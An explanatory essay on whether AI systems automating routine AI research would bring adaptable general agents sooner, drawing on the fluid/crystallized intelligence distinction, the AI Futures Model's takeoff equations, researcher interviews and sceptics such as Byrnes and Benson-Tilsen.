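# Would automating routine AI research bring adaptable general AI agents sooner?

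## Crystallized skill, fluid ability and the work of an AI lab

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems write code, run experiments and repair the computing infrastructure for them. Much of this work resembles something in their training, and they do it well. They do less well when a job has no close precedent, or when it requires picking up new knowledge over weeks, as a new employee would. If such systems took over much of the labour of AI research, would general agents arrive sooner? A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals across many domains and learns new tasks about as readily as a capable person.

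If the answer is yes, a period of capable but unadaptable AI will probably be short, since that AI would be working on its own replacement. If the answer is no, the period could last many years, and governments and employers could plan around it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that systems able to automate AI research might still need a lot of data, or slow trial and error, before they were much use for anything else. Policymakers could then use the lag between heavy automation inside the labs and large effects outside them to respond.

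### Two kinds of intelligence

The contrast between practised skill and adaptability comes from psychology. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel reasoning problems, and it depends very little on schooling. Crystallized intelligence is the use of knowledge and procedures a person has already learned. Psychologists test fluid intelligence with puzzles about abstract figures and crystallized intelligence with vocabulary questions.

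John Horn, Cattell's student and later collaborator, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who remembers algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients, adds *x* shoes to 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 shoes, and gets 100. A child who has never met algebra can get the same answer by noticing that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell which method produced it, and this is a standing difficulty in testing machines.

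The difficulty matters less with people because, in Horn's view, crystallized ability is what earlier fluid thinking leaves behind. A strong chess player must have learned the game, using abilities that would also have served for learning other things. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that we can't infer general ability from skill in this way for machines. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. That skill is little evidence of how the system would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for.

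Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The full definition measures efficiency over a stated range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations are from that experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests on this idea, applies the same standard to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The organisation's puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as that objects persist and that small quantities can be counted. This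 restriction is meant to prevent a system from scoring well just because it has learned a lot from text.

Chollet's distinction between an "intelligent system" and the "skill program" it produces is useful for thinking about AI labs. A skill program is a frozen copy of what the system can do at a particular task. If a training procedure produces a network that plays a video game, the procedure is the intelligent system and the network is the skill program. The network may handle levels of the game that it has never seen, but it will not learn to play a different game.

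A different definition for machines starts from computation. Here crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs when it can do very little thinking, for example when a question passes once through a trained neural network and an answer comes straight out. Fluid intelligence is the improvement that comes from letting the system use its whole capacity for thought, which includes both the extra computation and the procedures for spending it. It is a difference between two scores:

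fluid intelligence = performance with full computation − performance with minimal computation

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, illustrates this subtraction. DeepMind first trained a policy network on games between expert human players to rate the plausible moves in a position. A separate value network estimated who was winning. If AlphaGo had simply played the policy network's highest-rated move each time, that would have been crystallized play, like the move a strong player sees at first glance. In a real game it also ran a tree search. It followed the policy network's promising moves several turns ahead, evaluated the resulting positions, and searched further along the lines that still looked good. AlphaGo's fluid intelligence at Go was the difference between how well it played with the search and how well it played without it.

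AlphaGo also played against itself, and its developers used those games to train its networks further. This turned fluid ability into crystallized skill, because the policy network could then immediately suggest moves that had once required a long search. AlphaZero, its successor, did the same with only the rules and no human games. Some people expect AI research to repeat this loop on a much larger scale.

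How much fluid intelligence AlphaGo had depends on which of the two definitions we use. It had a great deal if we measure the gain from extra computation. By Chollet's standard, the whole system, including its search, looks like a skill program for Go, since no amount of searching would have taught it chess. The difference matters for general agents because the fluid ability they need is the capacity to work out *or learn* what to do in an unfamiliar situation. AlphaGo could work things out during a game, but it could not learn a new job.

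Language models have moved in the same lopsided way. Reasoning models, which became standard in 2025 and 2026, write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually do better when they can write more of them. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that raising the limit on AI agents' computation in a test changes their measured capability and even how fast the field appears to be advancing. On the computation-based definition, then, these models have fluid intelligence, and how much of it an evaluator finds depends partly on how much computation the evaluator allows.

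In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two models on ten abilities taken from the modern descendant of Cattell's theory, with ten points for each. GPT-4 (2023) got 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) got 57. On-the-spot reasoning, which is solving novel problems that habit alone cannot handle, rose from 0 to 7. Long-term memory storage, which is taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it, stayed at 0. Weighting the ten abilities equally is a fairly arbitrary choice, and a 2025 model is no guide to the best systems of late 2026. Still, the scores show that reasoning improved greatly in two years without any improvement in lasting learning. Toner and colleagues describe the same gap in the systems of that time, which could use their training data or the material supplied for a task but had no way to build up skill from one job to the next.

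So "crystallized" is a matter of degree when it describes a present-day AI system. Reasoning can itself become a practised habit, because labs train models on examples of good reasoning, many of them written by earlier models. Reasoning also always depends on knowledge, which is why mathematicians struggle to prove theorems in unfamiliar fields. A system strong in crystallized skill is one whose competence comes mostly from stored knowledge and practice, though it can still reason to some extent.

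### Who does what in an AI lab

How far such a system can help with AI research depends on what the research consists of. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same texts if it were trained on the hardest ones last. The lab first has to choose this idea over dozens of others. It then designs an experiment, deciding how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and how big an improvement would count. Someone has to write the code and run it on a cluster of chips for hours or days, watching for crashes. The results then need interpreting, because a small gain may be luck or a side effect of the new ordering. If the gain looks real, the lab tries the idea on larger models and finally decides whether to risk it in a full-scale training run.

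AI systems now do much of the middle of this sequence. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to follow up. In the example, an agent could write the code that reorders the texts, launch the runs, restart the ones that crash and plot the outcome. It might even have suggested the reordering. The staff would still decide whether the idea was worth a week of the cluster's time and whether the plot justified a larger trial. Scaling up is divided in the same way, since agents can do a good deal of the engineering but people decide how to use scarce computing power.

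The division resembles the one labs already had between research scientists and research engineers. As Toner and colleagues describe the jobs, scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap. At the 2025 workshop, most of the value of AI seemed to lie in engineering. One lab employee there had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Labs were also using language models at enormous scale to grade other models' outputs and filter training data, which had once required human judgment. AI systems were therefore already judging individual answers and documents, though people still judged the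 research itself.

A few terms follow from this. Routine research work is coding, debugging, running and monitoring experiments, and tuning a system toward a stated measure. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at judging what the results mean. AI R&D automation is the doing of AI research and engineering work, of either sort, by AI systems. (R&D is research and development.)

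The division between routine work and taste only loosely matches the one between crystallized skill and fluid ability. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research on a ladder of four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They note that the rungs overlap, since designing a new software system can demand more sophistication than carrying out a simple experiment. Routine work can also require fluid ability, as when someone tracks down a bug that nobody has seen before. Taste may owe a lot to years of watching experiments fail, in which case much of it is crystallized. If so, systems that adapt poorly might get further up the ladder than expected.

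Chollet distinguishes a learning process from the fixed skill programs it produces. In an AI lab, the whole lab acquires new skills, including its staff, training code and computers, and each released model is something like a skill program. Automating AI R&D means using those models in the process that produces new ones. Chollet's argument doesn't rule out that a fixed set of AI engineering skills could help build a better learner.

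### What "sooner" can mean

People who say that automation will bring general agents sooner may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that AI speeds up labs' work, so that they get more research done in a month than they would have without it. One can try to measure whether this is true and how large the speedup is, although AISI regards the future pace of progress as uncertain and sees reasons it could slow down as well as speed up.

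A stronger claim is that the additional research brings adaptable agents closer, rather than only making models better at what they already practise. A lab could double its rate of progress on coding tests without getting nearer to a general agent if its models still needed just as many examples to learn an unfamiliar job. The experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed on a closely related question. Some thought it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would have a broad set of abilities. Others expected its abilities to stay narrow unless someone paid to gather data and adapt it to each new field. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to sample efficiency (how well a system learns a new task from limited data) and to whether experts in a field can reason their way to an answer or must run one real experiment after another.

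Another claim is that nobody will stop before building adaptable agents. Even if automated research does lead toward them, a company might decide not to build them, or a government might forbid it. A period of routine automation could therefore be stable for either of two reasons. The research might not lead to general agents, in which case nobody has to do anything to keep the period stable. Or people might be choosing not to build such agents or preventing others from doing so, in which case the stability lasts only as long as their resolve and their ability to enforce the restriction. The two situations might look much alike from outside the labs for years.

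### Measuring the pace

Claims about speed need a unit. The usual one is effective compute, which combines the two ways of getting a more capable model, using more computation and using it better:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a level of capability took 10²⁵ operations to reach with last year's methods and takes a quarter as many with this year's. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen fourfold. If the lab also triples its training compute, its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has risen twelvefold.

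Overall acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than at an earlier baseline rate. It can be smaller than the speed-up of one part of the research, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold, and each further tripling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. If automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency triples twice a year and effective compute grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold. That is three triplings a year instead of two, so the overall acceleration is 1.5.

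Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of a lab's researchers, affects overall progress by speeding up algorithmic progress. If staff get four times as much done, algorithmic progress may only double, because many of their ideas have to wait for experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses to test ideas rather than for the final training run. An uplift of 4 would then yield an overall acceleration of 1.5, so both figures could describe the same lab.

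Effective compute does not measure how well a model learns on the job, a limitation that bears directly on the claim about direction. Toner and colleagues report that some companies track effective compute by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed training loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Predicting text well draws on many kinds of knowledge and reasoning, so a lower loss usually goes with a more capable model. But a new method could halve the computation needed to reach a given loss without making the model any faster at learning work it has not seen before.

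## The case that routine automation leads quickly to general agents

People who expect general agents soon after routine automation mostly accept that current systems learn poorly on the job. They think such systems can still do much of the work of finding a better learner. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI labs spend much of their effort on routine research work.
2. AI systems can do this work without being broadly adaptable.
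3. As routine work gets cheaper, labs test more ideas each month.
4. Some of those ideas would make AI systems more adaptable.
5. More adaptable systems take over more of the research, including the choice of what to try next, and improvements come faster still.

If all five hold, automating routine research brings general agents sooner. How much sooner depends on quantities that the list leaves out.

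Few people dispute that labs do a great deal of routine work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes in a model of researchers' productivity that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI (METR, 2026), and coding is only part of routine work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has argued that unadaptable systems could do nearly all of the research. He acknowledges that current systems don't keep learning after training and need far more data than people do, but he thinks a lab could work around both weaknesses. It could train on the experience of all its deployed agents at once, which might make up for each agent's need for so many examples. It could also give agents large collections of notes to consult, update the model often, and quickly build new practice environments. For example, a human engineer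 repairing a storage system might remember that it failed under heavy load last month. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions could read about the failure in a file and make the same repair.

Automating routine work should also let labs try more ideas. Suppose an idea would take an engineer two weeks to code and has a one-in-fifty chance of working. A lab that is short of engineers will leave it untried. If an agent can write the code overnight, the lab needs little more than computing time to test it. But computing time may be scarcer than engineering time. The five lab researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected experiment compute to hold progress back even if AI multiplied a lab's thinking 900-fold.

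The step from more ideas to more adaptable systems is the weakest in the argument. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts (changes in the basic way of building AI) to start soon after automation greatly speeds up research. He has continual learning and data efficiency in mind, but does not show why these shifts would follow. He also finds it plausible that human-level continual learning is only a few years away, but would not be very surprised if the field had come only a small fraction of the way there.

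Testing more ideas shortens the wait for a large gain in adaptability only if the extra ideas include some that could bring one. For illustration, suppose one in every 5,000 ideas would. A lab that tests 100 ideas a month will wait 50 months for it on average. If agents let the lab test 400 ideas a month, the wait falls to about a year. But if the 300 extra ideas are all small variations on current methods, which could never bring such a gain, the wait is still 50 months.

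### Two loops

The last step in the argument is a feedback loop, and there are two quite different loops that it could mean.

In a knowledge production loop, an AI system works out something new and adds it to what it knows. This improves its crystallized skill, so it can then work out harder things. AlphaGo did this when it trained on its own games. In an AI lab, the new knowledge might be that a certain way of filtering data helps, or that a promising training method fails in large models. Later models can learn the finding without repeating the experiment.

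In a fluid intelligence enhancement loop, the system improves the methods it uses to reason and learn. It might discover a better way to search through possible solutions, or a way for a network to keep learning after training. A system built with the new method is better at reasoning or learning in general, and so better at finding the next method.

The knowledge loop may turn many times before the enhancement loop advances one step. To build a network that learns on the job, for example, a lab might have to find out why networks lose old skills when they train on new material, which experiences are worth keeping, how to check that nothing important has been lost, and whether a fix that works in a small model also works in a large one. Each answer is an ordinary piece of knowledge that a system with modest fluid ability could help find. The resulting network would be a different kind of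 learner, so someone can regard present systems as unadaptable and still expect them to produce adaptable ones.

The knowledge loop could also transform the world without the other loop. If very many AI systems worked on open problems and later systems trained on the answers, the accumulated knowledge might be enough, even if no system's fluid ability were far above a human's. Vast economic or scientific change would therefore not show that general agents were close.

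The knowledge loop worked easily in Go because every game has a winner. It has been harder to apply to language models because in most fields feedback is slow or unclear and there are far more things to try. AI research is one of the easier fields because a lab can learn within hours whether a change lowered the training loss or made the code run faster.

### The AI Futures Model

Whether this happens quickly depends on how much automation speeds up research. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to estimate this. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. The group's December 2025 model is more cautious. It covers three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and the feedback that follows.

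The coding stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the latest version of the model, which the AI Futures Project released later in 2026, AI already multiplies the coding work of a lab's engineers by about 2. In the median case, this multiplier reaches 32 when the Automated Coder arrives. The forecasters suspect 32 is a little high and use 20 in a simplified calculation.

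Research speeds up by much less than that, because experiments need computing power as well as code. The December model combines the two like this:

experiment throughput = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × coding^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on experiment compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can substitute for the other, and the forecasters' median is about −0.155. At that value, each addition of coding labour helps less than the last if compute stays the same. The "coding" term is roughly the square root of the amount of coding labour, since a hundred programmers don't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one.

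The forecasters were very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% range of 2-fold to 201-fold. Suppose the true limit is 20-fold, about the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. If coding labour rises 32-fold and experiment compute stays fixed, the formula gives about 1.8 times the experiment throughput. This gain is useful but too small to bring general agents quickly by itself.

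The group had once expected AI to speed up research more before coding was fully automated. With median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027, and the new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from correcting the effect of early automation. The old model ignored diminishing returns. If AI permanently doubled the pace of research work, the model assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep growing twice as fast, no matter how many of the easy improvements researchers had already found. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated between present systems and that milestone, and partly because of an optimistic choice of method. Another year came from including the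 compute needed for experiments, which the old model had left out. The rest came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from revising other estimates.

Research taste enters as a multiplier:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A lab with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiments. In the December version, a top one-in-a-thousand researcher learns 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken. The lab's average taste therefore rises slowly while the AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then much faster once the AI is better than almost everyone. This stage ends when the AI matches the best human researcher and can do all of the lab's research.

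After that, progress depends on a race between better taste and harder problems. The model describes it with one more equation, in which *S* is algorithmic efficiency:

growth rate of *S* = research effort ÷ *S*^β

As *S* rises, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain. In the December model's median case, β was 0.315, so the lab needed about 24% more research effort after each doubling of *S* to keep the same growth rate. But that doubling improved the AI's taste by only about 19%. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, taste improved by more than the required effort grew, so each doubling took less time than the last. This is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs are held fixed.

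Progress could continue in the other simulations because computing power was still growing. The middle simulation took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, put his own estimate at two years, allowing for factors outside the model such as AI's help in making chips. Kokotajlo's estimate was a year and a half.

So fast progress in this model depends much more on research taste than on routine work. In the model, taste and coding skill both rise with effective compute, so the AI already has some taste by the time it masters coding. With his own settings, Kokotajlo found that AI taste matches the median lab researcher's at about the time AI makes coding ten times faster. If taste and coding skill turned out to be largely unrelated, the period between automated coding and automated research could be much longer.

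The link to general agents is even weaker. The model has a milestone for them, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the forecasters describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The model assumes that general ability increases with research ability, so it cannot be evidence for that relationship.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. The later update brought the dates only slightly closer. In its simplified calculation, Kokotajlo starts from a twofold coding speed-up and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. To reach a twentyfold speed-up, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which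 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast AI taste improves. But the group began to count the time needed to retrain a model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The forecasters got their December dates by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The dates depended heavily on one guess, about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses eight parameters, points out that this one of the forecasters' 33 could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since called the old method's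 weaknesses huge and now gives most weight to the coding speed-up. It gets similar dates from task length, coding speed-up and AI company revenue. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit their existing views.

### Inspiration and perspiration

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark respond to the objection that people still make the most important decision, which problems to work on. They argue that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is now very good at that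 sort of work. Favaro and Clark cite Edison's remark that genius is mostly perspiration, and say this hard work is becoming automated.

Even if AI never acquires good research taste, they argue, each researcher would direct far more work than before, so progress would still compound. They also doubt that AI will always lack it, because AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles and later learned to do both.

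This is a good argument that labs will move faster, but it has a gap when applied to general agents. Automating small improvements brings adaptability closer if adaptability will come from many of them. If it needs an idea on the scale of the Transformer, the history in the essay suggests that most of the automated work will be of another kind. Favaro and Clark allow for this in one of their three possible futures, a stall in which scaling up data and computing power cannot produce the judgment of a great researcher, and the field needs a new idea to get any further. They include it for completeness and consider it unlikely, because every ability they can measure has kept improving.

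Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a second future, in which AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. Efficiency gains keep compounding, but the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace, as human code review has begun to do at Anthropic. In the third future, AI systems design their own successors, and Anthropic expects the skills involved to transfer to the rest of science. Only this third future includes every step of the argument from routine work to general agents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people rate its models, although its essay says that having more time to prepare would probably be good.

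### How researchers divide

Researchers widely agree about the first part of the path from routine automation to general agents, but agree little about the rest. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project by itself, and finally runs whole projects. One company scientist thought that a model very good at coding would already be close to very good at machine-learning research.

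The researchers disagreed about what it would take to get from automating coding to automating research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he pictured as an enormous search through possible training choices. A PhD student thought that current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are, but still expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. If both of the student's beliefs are right, research could speed up without necessarily getting closer to a new kind of learner.

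Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since a model can generate any number of proposals. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Some thought engineers could overcome it, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

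Company researchers see the newest systems first, but Field and colleagues heard several other explanations for the divide between them and academics. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. The interviews are also more than a year old. Some participants were talking about AI that could handle software tasks of one or two hours, but by spring 2026 METR had found that an Anthropic model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

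Expectations about timing vary widely, even inside the companies. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, many employees believed in early 2026 that AI would soon automate their jobs, and some thought it plausible by the end of that year.

The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown brought the two camps into the same room. Fourteen people wrote the resulting report, and it thanks six other participants by name. Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation unfolds, and they describe four:

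- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Faster progress soon removes each bottleneck.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share here too, but the discoveries it makes are not enough to keep the improvements compounding, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some tasks resist automation, and they set the pace for everything else. The name comes from a rule in computing about the limited benefit of speeding up only part of a system.
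- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The argument from routine work to general agents depends on something like the explosion. It could still hold under a mild version of Amdahl's law, in which the tasks that are hard to automate slow research without stopping it. It could also hold for a while under an expanding pie, since people would supply whatever the AI lacked.

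The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they had much less hope of finding out in advance whether it would happen. For example, AI systems at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as evidence that the systems lacked general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software around the model and thought performance would jump once somebody fixed it. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, because the first tasks that labs automate may be unusually easy to specify and check.

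One of the workshop's proposals, from Toner and colleagues, is to track whether sample efficiency improves as labs automate more of their research. This is a more promising way to assess adaptability than another measure of coding speed. If automation is leading towards general agents, new models should need fewer and fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task.

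## The case that it speeds up the wrong research

Some sceptics accept that AI agents will make the labs much faster but still don't expect general agents to arrive much sooner, because they think the labs are refining a kind of AI that will never adapt well. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, in a discussion of his 2025 essay *A regime-change power-vacuum conjecture about group belief*. If he is right, automating routine work will produce more ideas but not more adaptable systems, because nearly all the extra ideas will be variations on a method that can't produce such systems.

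### A brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has developed this view in some detail. He expects general agents to come from a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI and which nobody has yet made to work. His evidence that it is possible is the human cortex, which he takes to be more or less one learning algorithm repeated across a hundred million similar units. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, and they have to specify the rest of the body too. Yet with this one design, barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savannah, humans invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which neuroscientists haven't found and language models don't have.

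Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitation. During training they learn to predict what a human writer would put next, and in use they output that prediction. Labs then add reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Byrnes thinks this contributes much less, because a model learns only whether a long attempt at a problem was right or wrong, while in ordinary text it gets a correction on every word it predicts.

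Byrnes points out that humanity invented language, mathematics and a world economy without any training data from outside. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore, would do anything like that. The models could write notes to themselves, but he thinks open-ended progress needs a network that keeps absorbing good new ideas into its weights, the connection strengths that store most of what it has learned.

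Byrnes expects language models to help invent this other paradigm only in the way that earlier research tools have helped, such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. In a February 2026 interview, he accepted a comparison of present AI to aeroplanes and of the next paradigm to rockets. He added that a heat tile invented for a rocket does nothing for aeroplanes, so people who care only about aeroplanes will dismiss it.

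The comparison points to a real weakness in automated research, which is that agents tuning a system toward a stated measure keep whatever improves that measure. If the measure is a language model's training loss or its score on coding tests, a component that would be useful in another kind of learner will look like a failed experiment. Because an automated lab would run more experiments than a human one, it would discard that component sooner.

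Byrnes also guesses that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. By his reading, the *AI 2027* scenario requires millions of person-years for the same stretch. He expects the computing needs to be tiny. A training run might use ten data-centre chips, and going from scratch to adult human level might take a couple of weeks.

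Under this second claim, language models could do more of the work than the first claim implies. Experiments in Byrnes's paradigm would need little computing power, the scarcity of which is a common reason to doubt automated research. A company with 100,000 chips could train ten thousand variants at a time, and agents could write the code for all of them. Byrnes also expects that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will supply the details. Language models are good at getting through papers. Thirty person-years is also a small job for an automated lab. If they could divide the work perfectly, ten thousand agents, each working at the pace of one researcher, would need about a day. In practice they would need longer.

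Most of that help would come late, though. Byrnes thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting a new paradigm to do anything noteworthy, since it has to build up its abilities without first imitating people. Until it does something noteworthy, an automated search may have no score that improves as it gets closer to the right idea. So his two claims are consistent, and together they narrow his disagreement with the optimists to whether language models can contribute much to that one discovery. If they can, or if a person makes the discovery first, routine automation could develop the paradigm very quickly. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new paradigm, because his concern is with what happens afterward.

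Some of Byrnes's critics think that the cortex, like a language model, mainly builds a large predictive model of the world, and that the important differences lie elsewhere in the brain. If so, a general agent might be a language model with some parts added, and the present labs would be well placed to add them. Critics also note that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, and none does much better. They infer that scale matters more than design. A defender of Byrnes can answer that all these designs may share the same limitation.

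Events since then have gone partly against him. In the interview Byrnes said he had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, and that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could already do. One of his examples has also become awkward for his argument. In 2025 he answered the objection that someone would already have found a better paradigm if one existed by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that mathematicians had failed to prove it despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

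On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day. The proof is inelegant, and Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

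The proof is evidence against the claim that language models can't build very far on new work of their own. It is weaker evidence about whether they could find a simple idea that everyone else has missed. Lean also let Alpöge and Claude confirm each step long before the whole proof was finished, and the search for a new paradigm has no such check.

### Ideas that take years

Benson-Tilsen's doubts rest on how people come to have deep ideas. He thinks most researchers never have an idea of the kind AGI requires, a lucky few have one, and only a rare genius has several. In his view, such an idea takes deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, so giving researchers ten times the spare time won't produce ten times as many ideas. He thought it unlikely that AI would speed up the research that really leads to AGI by much more than a factor of two. In early 2025 he put the chance that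 the big labs' work would lead to AGI by 2030 at below 4%.

He also makes the argument behind Amdahl's law. If a program spends half its running time on task A, cutting that time to almost nothing makes the program about twice as fast, and cutting it another tenfold makes almost no further difference. On this view, routine research work is task A, and coming up with really new ideas is one of the remaining tasks.

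A participant in the discussion replied that there is no shortage of good ideas for AGI, but many remain untested because nobody has had time to build and test them properly. This person expected to work about ten times faster with agents that could code an idea and run the experiments. Implementation work does seem to delay research on new ideas a lot. A machine-learning researcher who posts as leogao writes in *leogao's shortform* that they used to blame inexperience for the constant trouble with broken tools and petty details, but later decided that anyone doing novel work will always spend most of their time on such problems.

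An example with invented figures shows how both sides could be partly right. A researcher reaches a new idea after ten failed attempts, each of which takes two months to build and half a month to think over, for a total of 25 months. If agents cut the building time to a quarter of a month per attempt, the total falls to seven and a half months. The process gets several times shorter because much of it was building, but even instant building would leave five months of thinking.

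Benson-Tilsen answered that agents would be worst at implementing exactly these ideas, since nobody has written anything like them before. That was a fair point in early 2025, although the other participant had already got useful code from GPT-4 for unusual problems that a web search couldn't solve. Coding agents have improved so much since then that his argument is now weak for the building half of the struggle, but it still has force for the thinking half.

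To his credit, Benson-Tilsen has named three achievements that would count against him:

- An AI comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own.
- An AI does insightful science on its own.
- An AI performs as well as the language models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

AI's work in mathematics in 2026 comes close to the first achievement. Some time before the Riemann proof, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on how the primes are distributed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. This is only one case, and a new idea within a proof is a smaller achievement than a new concept that other people go on to use. But an AI that can supply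 such an idea in number theory might supply one in machine learning too. The third achievement would reveal the most about adaptability, and on that one the evidence favours the sceptics. In early 2026 Byrnes said that language models were improving partly because their training data was improving, and that he saw no sign of them needing less data.
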